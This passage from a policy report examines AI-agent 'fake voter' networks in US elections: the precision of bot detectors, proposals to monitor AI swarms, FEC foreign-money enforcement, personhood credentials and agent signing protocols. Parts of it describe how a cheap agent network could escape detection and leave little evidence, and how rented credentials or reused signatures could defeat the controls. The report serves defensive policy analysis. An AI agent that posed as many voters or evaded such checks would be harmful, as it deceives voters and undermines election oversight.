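A coordination detector would have picked up the campaigners' behavior. Their posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical, compared with about 0.6 for the ordinary agents' posts. They also reposted more of the same material. But all ten were promoting the same candidate and hashtag. Ten sincere volunteers for one candidate would probably also resemble each other more than ten random users do, and the study did not include such a group for comparison.

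### Why most flagged accounts may be human

A detector that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if agents are rare. The base rate is the share of all accounts that agents in fact run. The false positive rate is the share of human-run accounts that the detector wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that agents in fact run, and it follows from Bayes' rule:

P(agent, if flagged) = P(flagged, if agent) × P(agent) / [P(flagged, if agent) × P(agent) + P(flagged, if human) × P(human)]

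Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and agents run 1 percent of them. That makes 100,000 agent accounts and 9.9 million human accounts. A detector that catches 90 percent of agent accounts and wrongly flags 2 percent of human accounts will flag 90,000 agent accounts and 198,000 human accounts. Its precision, the share of flagged accounts that agents run, is 90,000/288,000, or 31 percent.

Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1 percent cuts the number of wrongly flagged people to 9,900 and raises precision to 90 percent. The next table shows how much precision also depends on the base rate, for a detector that catches 90 percent of agents.

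| Share of accounts run by agents | Precision at a 2% false positive rate | Precision at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 47% |
| 1% | 31% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% | 99% |

A detector's flags become more reliable as agents become more common, provided that its error rates stay the same. The *TeleTwin* simulation suggests that those rates might rise, since large numbers of AI-written posts could make people and agents harder to tell apart. Nobody knows what share of accounts on any large platform are run by agents, so a company that advertises a detector's precision is partly guessing.

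Detectors can look more reliable on benchmarks than on real platforms because benchmarks contain a larger share of bots. Agents made up 34 percent of the accounts in the *BotSim* data. Suppose a detector misclassifies 10 percent of agents and 10 percent of people, roughly the error rate of the best method in that test. Of the accounts it flagged, 83 percent would be agents in the *BotSim* data, but only 8 percent would be agents on a platform where they run 1 percent of accounts.

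A second test can greatly improve precision. If another detector that also catches 90 percent of agents and wrongly flags 2 percent of people examined the 288,000 accounts flagged in the first example, it would keep 81,000 agents and 3,960 people, raising precision to 95 percent. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a retired teacher who posts all day in careful, formal prose might set off both. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as login records if the first test uses text.

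### AI swarms and the case for constant monitoring

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that platforms should run detectors all the time. They are worried about a more capable adversary than the networks found so far. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that does five things:

- It keeps persistent identities and memory.
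- It coordinates toward shared goals while varying its tone and content.
- It adapts in real time to how people and platforms respond.
- It needs little human oversight.
- It can operate across several platforms.

The 686 fake voters of 2024 probably would not qualify, because they never answered people's replies and nobody has shown that they adapted. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that, as of October 2026, there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. They expect operations combining people and AI to come first.

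In their 2025 proposal, Schroeder and colleagues call for detectors that continuously scan live traffic for improbable patterns of coordination, with public audits of the results. They argue that because these detectors examine behavior, nobody has to decide which political claims are true. They also argue that platforms may not act voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising revenue, and users can't punish a platform for bots they don't notice. They expect constant monitoring to make an operation more expensive and more likely to be exposed, even if it can't stop every one.

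The speed of an election campaign is another argument for constant monitoring. If detection starts only after a complaint, the results could come too late to help voters, as the trace of the fake Biden calls did.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish a swarm from a sudden burst of grassroots activity, and that operators may train swarms to imitate one. They also warn that governments could use a badly designed mandate to punish selected platforms. The audits are meant to limit misuse, and the *TeleTwin* results suggest that auditors should ask for the false positive rate for each political community as well as the overall rate.

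Constant monitoring also gives a detector more chances to be wrong about the same person. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, one scan of the imaginary platform wrongly flags 9,900 people. If the platform scanned every month and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 118,000 people at least once in a year. In practice, the detector would probably flag many of the same people repeatedly, which would lower the total but be worse for those affected.

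### What a flag can justify

A platform can justify having staff review flagged accounts even if only 31 percent of them are run by AI agents, because a review does little harm to an honest user. The main limit is labor. If each of the 288,000 flagged accounts took ten minutes to review, the platform would need 48,000 hours, or about 24 people working full time for a year. The reviewers would also need information the detector lacked, since people who only read the posts would do little better than chance.

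Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields" that label posts very likely to come from a swarm and let users hide them. This is milder than removing the posts, but a false label encourages a voter's neighbors to ignore her. Even at 90 percent precision, 9,900 people on the imaginary platform would be falsely labeled. A platform could reduce the harm by describing only what it has measured, such as "This account often posts the same material as 300 others." It usually can't support the claim that an account is a bot.

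A platform can close an account under its own rules without proving anything in court, but a detection score alone is a poor basis for removal. If the platform closes a real person's account, she may lose her main way of taking part in the last week of a campaign, while an operator with a thousand fake voters loses very little when the platform closes one of them. Before removing an account, the platform should have a second kind of evidence, such as signs that one operator controls it along with other accounts, and should offer an appeal with a decision before the vote.

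No detector's output is nearly enough to support a fine or a conviction. A precision of 90 percent means that nine in ten flagged accounts are run by agents, which is weak evidence of what any one defendant did. Even if the flag is correct, the authorities still have to prove whom the agent was acting for and, under laws such as California's, what that person intended.

A flag can still help start a case. Without a complaint like the one in New Hampshire, a cluster of suspicious accounts may be the best reason an investigator has to ask a platform for its login and payment records.

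## The ban on foreign money and the search for hidden principals

Payment records are the traditional evidence in American campaign finance cases. Federal campaign law has barred foreign nationals from funding elections since 1976, and a foreigner who breaks the ban has good reason to conceal it by acting through someone else. Past cases show what evidence exposes a hidden principal and how much of that evidence a campaign run by AI agents would leave.

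### What the ban covers

Under the U.S. Code's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals*, foreign nationals may not "directly or indirectly" give money or any "other thing of value" in connection with a federal, state or local election. They also may not spend money on elections independently, and nobody may solicit or accept their contributions. The ban applies to foreign governments and companies as well as individuals.

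The eCFR's *Prohibition on contributions, donations, expenditures, independent expenditures, and disbursements by foreign nationals*, the regulation that implements the law, also bars anyone from knowingly giving "substantial assistance" to a prohibited contribution or expenditure. Acting "knowingly" includes ignoring facts that would lead a reasonable person to ask where the money came from, such as a foreign address, passport or bank account. A committee that notices such a sign can protect itself by getting a copy of the donor's valid US passport, unless it actually knows that the money is foreign. An American texting company that ran agents for a client and ignored such signs might therefore be liable along with the client.

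The court in *Bluman* read the law as still allowing foreigners to spend money on political issues. The ban would probably not cover the Chinese accounts that X accused of turning Americans against data centers if those accounts never urged a vote for or against a candidate.

It is less clear whether the ban covers ballot measures. The FEC's *Report to the Committees on Appropriations on Enforcing the Foreign National Prohibition* (2018) describes a complaint about two donations to a Los Angeles ballot measure committee, $150,000 from the US subsidiary of a Luxembourg company and $75,000 from a company in Cyprus. The commissioners couldn't agree whether a ballot measure counts as an "election", so they closed the case.

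The commission has also advised that foreigners may volunteer for a campaign if they don't help manage it or make decisions about its money. The value of their work doesn't count as a contribution. A Canadian who ran his own AI agent for an American campaign without pay might qualify for this exemption, although the commission had human volunteers in mind.

The exemption doesn't cover a volunteer's expenses when someone else pays them. In 2016 the Australian Labor Party paid for Australian volunteers to travel to the United States and work on Bernie Sanders's presidential campaign. The commission treated the $24,422 in expenses as an illegal contribution, and the party and the campaign each paid a $14,500 penalty. By the same logic, a foreign party that paid the Canadian's computing bills would probably be making a contribution.

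### From complaint to penalty

A foreign-money case at the FEC usually goes through four stages:

1. Someone files a complaint, which anyone may do. Cases can also start with an FEC audit, a referral from another agency or a violator who reports himself.
2. The accused may respond, and the commission's lawyers recommend what to do.
3. The commissioners vote on whether there is "reason to believe" that a violation occurred. If they find that there is, they can authorize an investigation or start negotiating a settlement.
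4. If they later find "probable cause", they must try to settle. If that fails, they can sue in federal court.

A penalty in such a case therefore requires either the violator's agreement or a successful lawsuit. The Justice Department handles criminal prosecutions, which require a knowing and willful violation.

The FEC has six seats, and no more than three members may belong to the same party. NOTUS's *The FEC's Investigation Backlog is Growing* notes that major enforcement actions need four votes. In the FEC's *MUR #7165*, three of five commissioners voted to find that Jesse Benton, a political consultant, had knowingly and willfully solicited a foreign contribution, but the motion failed for lack of a fourth vote. Great America PAC, the political committee in the case, settled.

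The four-vote rule keeps one party from using the commission to punish the other, but it lets either party block a case. Ravel (2017), a Democratic commissioner, reported that deadlocks rose from 2.9 percent of substantive votes in enforcement cases closed in 2006 to a much larger share in 2016. She accused a bloc of her colleagues of using the rule as a veto.

### The donation to Jeb Bush's super PAC

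The best-documented foreign-money case began with a March 2016 opinion article in The New York Times by the FEC commissioner Ellen Weintraub. She wrote about *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court ruling that let corporations spend freely on elections. The article gave Jon Schwarz, a reporter at The Intercept, the idea of looking for foreign money. Weintraub later recounted in *Statement of Reasons of Chair Ellen L. Weintraub* that Schwarz and his colleague Lee Fang searched a public database of donations and found suspicious ones to Right to Rise USA, a super PAC that supported Jeb Bush for president. Super PACs can raise unlimited sums but must spend them independently of the candidate.

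The donor was American Pacific International Capital, a California company that had given $1 million in March 2015 and $300,000 in June. Gordon Tang and Huaidan Chen, a Chinese couple, owned a majority of its foreign parent company. The donations could still have been legal, because an American subsidiary may give money it has earned in the United States if no foreigner takes part in the decision. But Tang, the company's chairman, told reporters that his brother-in-law had asked him to "donate, so I did, I don't really mind", according to The Intercept's *Intercept Investigation Leads to Record Fines Over Foreign Campaign Contributions* (2019).

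The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint on August 10, 2016, a week after the articles appeared. The settlements that FEC (2019) published quote emails from early 2015. Neil Bush, the candidate's brother, who sat on the company's board and raised money for the super PAC, wrote that Tang had "expressed interest in donating legally" through the company. Tang had his wife respond by writing to his brother-in-law, an American citizen and the company's executive director: "Gordon wants you to follow up this matter."

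Tracing the money alone might have helped the defense. The company maintained that the donated money came from its American business. In its response to the complaint, it pointed to an account that had received part of the profit from a property sale that earned more than $11 million, according to the FEC's *First General Counsel's Report*. The commission based its finding on Tang's part in the discussions, which bank records would not have shown.

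The commissioners nearly failed to open an investigation. The vote record in the FEC's *MUR #7122* shows that the first motion to proceed against the company failed despite a three-to-two majority. The commissioners then approved a different version of the legal analysis and voted five to zero to go ahead. Two motions to pursue Right to Rise failed on two-to-two votes, though in October 2018 the commission did find reason to believe that it had broken the law.

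In March 2019, 31 months after the complaint and more than two years after the election, the company agreed to pay $550,000 and the super PAC $390,000. The penalties totaled 72 percent of the amount donated. Weintraub wrote that "the system worked". But The Intercept pointed out that the case was unusual because super PACs must disclose their donors and the company's executives had admitted on tape that foreigners were involved. If the money had gone to a group that doesn't name its donors, the reporters would have had nothing to search for.

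Large penalties for foreign contributions are rare. The National Law Review reports that a group of cases involving the Democratic National Committee and the fundraiser John Huang led to $719,500 in penalties for foreign contributions and other violations. The Campaign Legal Center's *FEC Issues Record-Breaking Civil Penalty in CLC Foreign National Contribution Ban Complaint* reports a later penalty of $975,000 against Zekelman Industries, Wheatland Tube and Barry Zekelman, after the group's 2019 complaint.

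### Straw donors

American Pacific gave under its own name. A more careful foreigner could use a straw donor, a person who gives someone else's money under his or her own name. Federal law bans this whether the money is foreign or American, and also bans people from knowingly letting their names be used this way.

Straw donors are hard to expose from public filings because the donor on record is a real person who may be entitled to give. An investigator has to show where that person got the money. One complaint to the FEC alleged that an American had taken money from a Chinese national and passed it through an intermediary to a super PAC called Floridians for a Strong Middle Class. The commission dismissed the complaint in 2017 because the evidence didn't support an inference that the money was foreign.

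Prosecutors have stronger tools. They can obtain search warrants, and the threat of prison can persuade insiders to talk. In November 2022, a federal jury convicted Benton over a different payment from the one in his FEC case. A Russian businessman had wired $100,000 to Benton's consulting firm in 2016, and Benton had donated $25,000 in his own name to support Donald Trump's campaign. Benton and an associate had disguised the transfer with an invoice for consulting work, but the transfer from abroad and the later donation left a record that jurors could follow.

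Good evidence can still go unused. The Campaign Legal Center's *FEC Must Hold NYC Mayor Eric Adams Accountable for Campaign Finance Fraud* describes evidence that the FBI gathered and a grand jury set out in an indictment of Adams, then mayor of New York. The charges included soliciting foreign money for his campaigns, and he allegedly took part in arrangements to use American citizens as straw donors, which would have hidden the foreign sources. The Justice Department then moved to drop the charges. The Campaign Legal Center took the matter to the FEC, which has been unable to vote on any case since May 2025.

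The FEC's lawyers have also found foreign money without securing a penalty for it. American Ethane was an American company with an American chief executive, but three Russians owned 88 percent of it. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The FEC is Allowing Foreign Money to Influence Our Elections*, the company had no income in the United States and used loans from foreign-owned companies to make its political contributions. The lawyers recommended enforcement over the foreign money, but the group reports that the Republican commissioners blocked it.

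### How many complaints end in a penalty

The FEC publishes no penalty rate for foreign-money complaints. Its 2018 report describes 22 recent cases or groups of related cases, selected as examples. Nine ended in a civil penalty. Violators had reported five of those nine themselves, and FEC audits uncovered two more. Only two of the 14 cases that the report attributes to outside complaints led to a penalty.

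The examples in the table, including American Pacific from 2019, show how much the outcomes varied.

| Case | How it came to light | Foreign money | Civil penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Pacific and Right to Rise | Reporters searched donation records | $1,300,000 | $940,000 |
| Los Angeles ballot measure | Complaint | $225,000 alleged | None |
| Transurban, an Australian company | The company reported itself | $180,750 | $33,000 |
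| Francisco Canseco's congressional campaign | FEC audit | $100,000 | $62,500 |
| Australian Labor Party and Bernie Sanders | Complaint | $24,422 | $29,000 |

The commission often drops cases that involve small sums. It split three to three over $3,000 from three companies in Nova Scotia. It dismissed a complaint about $100 in donations to local candidates in Texas, and another about $70 from a Mexican citizen who later became a permanent resident. Dropping such cases is sensible when staff is limited, but a foreign operator could run a network of AI agents for a similar amount.

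The FEC's *Enforcement Statistics for Fiscal Years 1977-2026* (2026) covers all kinds of campaign finance violations. From fiscal year 2021 through 2025, the commission closed 835 cases in its main enforcement program, and 144 of them, or 17 percent, ended in a settlement. The average penalty in settled cases was $41,820 in 2025. The FEC's *Status of Enforcement* (2026) gives an average of 502 days from receiving a case to closing it in 2025, down from 852 days in 2021. Even 502 days is far too long for a case to affect the election in which the violation took place.

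A violator's chance of punishment may differ from the 17 percent settlement rate. Many complaints are unfounded, so the rate may be higher among people who actually broke the law. But the figures leave out violations that nobody notices. If half of all violators ended up in an FEC case and 17 percent of those settled, about 9 percent of violators would be punished. If only one violator in a hundred ended up in a case, the share would be less than 0.2 percent. The FEC's figures can't show which is closer to the truth.

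The commission's methods for finding foreign money are also better at catching donors who don't hide. Its analysts review campaign finance reports and question a committee if contributions from foreign addresses exceed a set threshold. A foreigner who uses an American straw donor's address would pass this check.

The Campaign Legal Center's *FEC relies on candidates' 'good faith' when it comes to foreign donations* recounts that the FEC's inspector general called the commission's reliance on candidates' good faith "insufficient oversight". Brendan Fischer, who worked for the center, thought the most worrying foreign contributions would be six- or seven-figure sums to groups that don't disclose their donors. In 2021, The Hill's *FEC watchdog raises concerns about foreign money in US politics* reported that the commission had rarely investigated allegations of foreign influence.

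### The commission without a quorum

From May 1, 2025, the FEC had too few members to act on any of these cases (FEC, *Notice of Lack of Quorum*, 2026). Three Republican commissioners resigned during 2025 and President Trump fired Weintraub, leaving two Democrats on a commission that needs four members to act (Greenwood, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, 2026). Trump announced two Republican nominees in February 2026, but the Senate had still not voted on them by the November midterms.

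The ban stayed in force, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases. According to the FEC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), FEC staff could also continue investigations that the commissioners had already authorized. Only two of these investigations were active at the end of June 2026, and the commission had not opened a new one since fiscal year 2024.

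Complaints kept arriving. The commission had 161 pending matters in April 2025, according to Campaigns & Elections' *New Chair Takes Over a Paralyzed Federal Election Commission*, and its status report lists 307 at the end of June 2026. It closed no matters and collected no civil penalties in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026. Thirteen of the pending matters concerned foreign nationals, but the public version of the report blacks out the names, countries and deadlines.

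The delay can end a case because the commission has five years to seek a civil penalty. The status report lists 95 matters nearing that limit. Cases also neared the limit after the commission lost its quorum in 2019. The Fulcrum reported that 333 cases were pending by the end of March 2020 and that 90 were about to lapse.

A delay this long would probably have ended the case against American Pacific. The company made its first donation in March 2015 and settled in March 2019. An extra 19 months would have pushed the settlement to October 2020, after the five-year limit had passed for both donations, unless the company had agreed to extend the deadline.

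The FEC's lack of a quorum also mattered for AI. Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer wrote to the FEC about artificial intelligence in July 2026, and in early October the agency still couldn't enforce the law, according to CBS News' *the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026).

The Senate was expected to vote on the two nominees on the evening of December 7, 2026. Their confirmation would give the commission four members, two from each party. Enforcement requires four votes, so every decision to pursue a case would have to be unanimous.

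### What an agent-run campaign leaves behind

In the successful cases, investigators traced the money to a donor and learned from insiders or their emails who had made the decision. They also relied on recipients, who often had to report the donation. An agent-run campaign may leave much less of this evidence.

Suppose someone runs 500 fake voters for a month before a congressional election, using an open-weight model on a computer he already owns. His only new expenses might be a few hundred dollars for phone numbers and internet connections. His bank statement would show ordinary purchases that nobody would connect with an election. If he were a foreigner and an investigator found the purchases, the sum would still be smaller than others the FEC has declined to pursue.

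He also needs few people to help him. At least five people discussed or arranged American Pacific's donation, and several of them wrote emails about it. A volunteer working alone has no colleagues who might talk and no contract or invoice. However, he has to give his agents instructions. A file of instructions to pose as 500 voters and support a particular candidate would be stronger evidence of intent than anything in Tang's emails. But an investigator would have to know whose computer to search and find the file before the volunteer deleted it.

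A consultant is easier to investigate because the campaign that hires him has to report what it pays him, and there will probably be invoices and messages. Even a cheap operation can leave witnesses. Steve Kramer's fake Biden recording cost little, but the magician who made it could describe what Kramer had asked for. A consultant could now use an AI agent to do much of that work alone, leaving one fewer witness.

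An outside group usually has officers and a bank account, and may also pay a vendor. Bank and vendor records could show that the group ran the agents, but if it doesn't disclose its donors, the records may not be enough to identify a foreign donor. Investigators enforcing a rule against posing as many separate voters wouldn't need to know who funded the group, because the group itself would be the violator.

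The biggest difference is that fake voters don't need a recipient. Right to Rise had to report American Pacific's name, which is how the reporters found the donation, and the commission could penalize the super PAC as well as the donor. A candidate praised by 500 fake voters has nothing to report and may not know they exist. Their praise is also weak evidence against her, because a rival could have set up a clumsy network to embarrass her. Without a public filing, an investigator has to ask the platform who opened the accounts, and the platform may never have checked.

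## Credentials for people and registration of agents

A platform could check who is behind an account before the account posts anything, and so rely less on statistical detectors, which guess from behavior. A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to a real and distinct person, without revealing which person. An agent identifier, introduced in the discussion of phone calls, ties an agent's actions to a registered operator.

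### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a system built on two things they thought AI could not do: pass for a person offline and forge advanced cryptography. It would work like this:

1. A voter enrolls with an issuer, which could be a government or a company. She provides evidence that she could only have obtained in person, such as a passport or an iris scan. The issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before.
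2. The issuer puts the credential on her phone.
3. When she opens an account, the platform asks for proof. Her phone responds with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that she holds a valid credential and hasn't used it on this platform yet.
4. The platform stores a pseudonym that is specific to that platform. If she tries to open a second account, the platform can refuse.
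5. She renews the credential from time to time, which limits how long a thief or a borrower can use it.

The issuer knows that a user enrolled but doesn't learn where she uses the credential. A platform learns that a person holds the account but receives a pseudonym instead of her name, and a second platform receives a different pseudonym. Even if the issuer and both platforms pooled their records, the credential wouldn't connect her accounts, although ordinary tracking through her browser still might.

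The same privacy makes the credential useless for tracing. A platform can suspend a rule-breaker and stop her from returning under a new name, but it can't tell an election authority who she is. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who wants to sue an agent's principal must first identify the principal, which a credential alone doesn't do. A credential can therefore make fake voters rarer or more expensive, but it doesn't help punish the person who runs them.

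It also doesn't show who wrote a post. The volunteer whose agent posted 200 replies could prove that she is a real person, open an account and then hand it to her agent. Adler and colleagues note that a platform that wanted to forbid this would still need to look for signs of automation, such as an account that is active at all hours.

### What companies have built since 2024

The most visible product of this kind is World ID. Its developer, Tools for Humanity, verifies people with the Orb, a ball-shaped camera that scans the face and irises to check that someone is human and hasn't enrolled before (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded the project.

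World set out to verify a billion people. It had verified 10 million by January 2025, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million ‘verified humans’ amid continued legal blocks*. By April 2026 about 17.9 million had signed up, Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reported, but only about 1.1 million of them were in North America. Even if all 1.1 million lived in the United States, they would be well under 1 percent of its adults.

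World's user counts can overstate how many people have had an Orb scan, because people can hold a World ID without one. In April 2025, Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven’t scanned their eyeballs* found that World's blockchain account claimed 26.1 million IDs when the company had verified only 12.35 million people. Each company that accepts World ID chooses which of three levels of verification to require: a selfie, a government document or a visit to an Orb. A selfie would be a weak defense against fake voters, since AI can increasingly imitate a person on camera.

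Several companies accept World ID or are testing it. Tinder offers an optional "verified human" badge worldwide, and Zoom made a World ID check available to its business customers in October 2026. Torpey points out that some of the first financial firms to sign up for the Zoom check, or their crypto arms, had bought World's digital token. Their interest is therefore weak evidence of wider demand. DocuSign was testing World ID for signatures in April. Few people argue about elections on any of these services. However, Fortune (2026) reported that Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, has suggested that some proof of humanity may become inevitable there.

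World is also extending the idea to agents. Its AgentKit lets a verified person delegate to an agent, according to DL News, and the company is working with Okta and Vercel on ways to confirm that a human approved an AI system's actions. *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) reports that in October the company launched tools for banks that include agent verification.

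### What 10,000 personas would cost

People can rent out or sell their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" if platforms set no limits, with people verifying accounts and then handing them to bots. If renting one credential for a campaign cost $20, an invented price, and a platform allowed one account per credential, an operator who wanted 10,000 personas would pay $200,000.

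Each fake account needs a separate rental, so the cost grows with the size of the network. The 686 accounts of 2024 would have cost $13,720, or about 11 cents for each of their 130,000 posts. But the operator can spread the price over more accounts if the rules are looser:

Cost per account = rental price ÷ (accounts allowed per platform × number of platforms)

A platform might let each person have three accounts, for example to keep work and politics separate. If five platforms did this, renting one credential for $20 would provide 15 accounts, at $1.33 each. On a single such platform, 10,000 personas would require 3,334 credentials and cost about $67,000.

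Suspensions raise the operator's costs. If the one-account platform suspended half of the 10,000 personas, replacing them would cost another $100,000. Without credentials, the operator could replace them almost for free. A mediocre detector therefore does more damage to a network when each lost account costs money to replace.

The real rental price could be far from $20. People already solve CAPTCHAs for bots at a fraction of a cent per CAPTCHA. World has given people tokens for iris scans, and DL News has reported that hustlers exploited homeless people to game World's scanning stations. If credentials rented for $1, the 10,000 personas would cost only $10,000. The price should be higher if people who rent out their credentials risk losing their own access to a platform or have to reappear in person for each renewal.

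Even a cost of $200,000 wouldn't stop everyone, since American Pacific gave $1.3 million to Jeb Bush's super PAC. But having to spend another $10,000 would stop a lone volunteer who could otherwise run 500 fake voters for a few hundred dollars.

Renting would also create evidence that an agent-run campaign wouldn't otherwise leave. The operator would have to pay thousands of people, directly or through a broker, and any of them might talk. If 10,000 people each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting the scheme, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them reported it. A careful operator would hire a broker who didn't know the client's name, but investigators could still question the broker and trace the payments.

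A popular campaign might get credentials without paying for them. If 10,000 real supporters lent their accounts to the campaign's agent, every persona would have a consenting citizen behind it. This arrangement resembles the gun-control app whose users let it tweet on their behalf, and it isn't obvious that a rule against posing as many separate voters should forbid it.

### How an agent signs its requests

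To enforce a rule with agent identifiers, an authority would need to know who operates an agent, recognize its actions, keep a record of them and withdraw the identifier after a violation. Web Bot Auth, a protocol for identifying automated visitors to websites, works well for recognizing an agent's actions but leaves much of the rest to others.

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, and Major works for Google. The protocol has five steps:

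1. An operator creates a pair of digital keys. The agent signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, which the operator publishes at a web address.
2. When the agent visits a website, it signs its request and includes that address.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can log the request under that address, limit how often the agent visits or block it.
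5. If someone steals the private key, the operator removes the matching public key from the address. Websites stop accepting the stolen key once they refresh their copies.

OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent, Operator, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, and Google was experimenting with signatures. Cloudflare, Amazon's AWS and Vercel already check them for websites. In October 2025, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, set up a working group to develop a protocol for these signatures. The group's specifications were due by the end of April 2026, but the protocol was still a draft in September.

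A valid signature proves only that someone with the right key signed the request. Meunier and Major note that it doesn't show who operates the agent or whether the agent is benign. A missing signature proves even less, because most requests, including those from people, are unsigned.

The record would also be imperfect evidence of what an agent posted. The minimum signature covers the name of the website and the agent's address, but not the text of a post. Anyone who intercepts a request can reuse its signature on the same website until the signature expires, and the recommended maximum lifetime is 24 hours. An operator accused of posting something illegal could therefore argue that somebody else had attached the agent's signature to the post. Agents can sign the text too, but the protocol doesn't require it.

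The sample key in the draft lasts 30 days, and operators should remove old keys once they expire. FEC cases take well over a year on average, so unless the website saved the public key, it might be impossible to check the signature by then.

### Who registers the agents

A companion draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, describes a "card" where an operator can list an agent's name, contact details and purpose. Almost every field is optional. A registry can be a plain list of web addresses and cards, and one sample entry is a card containing only the name "Inline Bot". Operators fill in the cards themselves, so the cards have the same weakness as the form Lingo relied on in the Biden robocall case.

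The legal paper *How to Count AIs* (2026) compares this with how a bank checks a company, by looking it up in a state registry and contacting its managers. An agent has no manager to contact, so the paper calls for a public registry, which does not exist yet, where anyone could check an agent's credentials and trace its ownership.

Another design, *AgentDID* (2026), would have a qualified issuer check an operator's claims and sign a credential for the agent. An election commission could be the issuer and certify that an agent works for a named committee. Voters could then tell the committee's agent from an impostor.

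*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that registration alone doesn't stop one operator from running many agents that look independent. Iris scans can limit people to one credential, but anyone can copy an agent at almost no cost, and no current standard guarantees that registered agents are distinct. For campaign rules, verifying the operators would be enough, because a thousand agents registered to one committee aren't deceptive if everyone can see the committee's name on all of them.

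Withdrawing an identifier is harder than issuing one. Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism, and only whoever controls an agent's address can remove its keys. An election authority would have to ask each website to block the address, and the operator could then set up another address. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognize them. For a ban to work, the registry would have to keep a record of the operator and refuse to register the operator's next agent.

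### The four cases

Personhood credentials add little for agents that campaigns run openly, since everyone can know which organization is responsible for them. Identifiers suit these agents better, but Web Bot Auth would miss the most common examples because it covers agents that visit somebody else's website. A chatbot on a campaign's own site only answers visitors, and the agents that texted Wisconsin voters worked through phone carriers. A regulator would need a separate register for these chatbots and texting agents.

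Against accounts that pass for voters, credentials are more useful than registration. The operator of a fake network wouldn't register his agents, and his unsigned posts would look like everyone else's. A credential requirement would force him to find a real person for each account, or for every few accounts.

A voter's personal agent could use both a credential for the voter and a registration for the agent. The volunteer's replies could carry a label showing that an agent posted them on behalf of a verified person. That would answer the complaint that she is pretending to be a crowd, though readers still wouldn't know whether she had read the replies. If her agent used Web Bot Auth through a commercial provider, the signature would probably identify the provider rather than her. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individual people, because websites could use them for tracking.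 An investigator would have to ask the provider which customer had sent the agent.

If an agent campaigns without being told to, a registered identifier could lead to its owner, who could then switch the agent off. A credential would let the platform suspend the account without learning whose it was. Neither would show whether the owner knew about the campaigning, which matters if the law requires intent.

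### Anonymity, exclusion and the power of issuers

Mandatory credentials could discourage people from speaking anonymously, a right that *McIntyre* protects in American campaigns. The reply is that a credential reveals far less than the name and address Ohio demanded in that case. Schroeder and colleagues favor "verified-yet-anonymous" posting because real-name rules could expose dissidents and whistleblowers. But such a system protects anonymous speakers only if it works as designed and people believe that it does. A dissident may not want to test whether her government's credential is untraceable. Adler and colleagues also warn that readers may discount people who refuse to use one.

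Some people couldn't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite a figure of around 850 million people worldwide who have no official identity document. Issuers could accept other evidence, such as biometrics or people who vouch for one another, but these have drawbacks. In April, World planned to install enough Orbs in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles for most residents to be within 5 to 10 minutes of one. A voter in rural Wisconsin might have to travel much farther to comment on her state's election. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, but full proof of humanity still requires an Orb, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026).

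Issuers would gain power over who may speak. A hostile government could withhold credentials from its opponents, and a dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. An issuer can also lose staff or face government restrictions. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026) reports that Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June 2026, after its chief information security officer and its chief legal and privacy officer left. Some countries have temporarily banned the company's operations or opened investigations over privacy and security.

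Adler and colleagues would reduce the danger of a bad issuer by having several issuers and independent audits. Voters could then leave an issuer they distrusted. But having several issuers would also make a fake crowd easier to assemble, because each person could obtain a credential from every issuer. If a platform accepted four issuers and couldn't tell that their credentials belonged to the same person, 2,500 people could obtain credentials for the 10,000 personas.

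### Voluntary labels, political advertisers or every account

Voluntary labels, such as Tinder's badge, are the easiest to introduce. Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* confirms that the badge is optional. Adler and colleagues argue that even an optional signal can become informative, because trustworthy people have a reason to display it and others will draw conclusions from its absence.

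That requires almost everyone to take part. On the imaginary platform with 10 million accounts, agents run 1 percent of the accounts, and this example assumes that no agent has a badge. If 1 percent of people have one, agents still run only 1.01 percent of the accounts without badges. If 90 percent of people have one, agents run 9 percent. Even if 99 percent do, about half of the accounts without badges belong to humans, and a platform that treated a missing badge as proof of automation would misclassify all of those humans.

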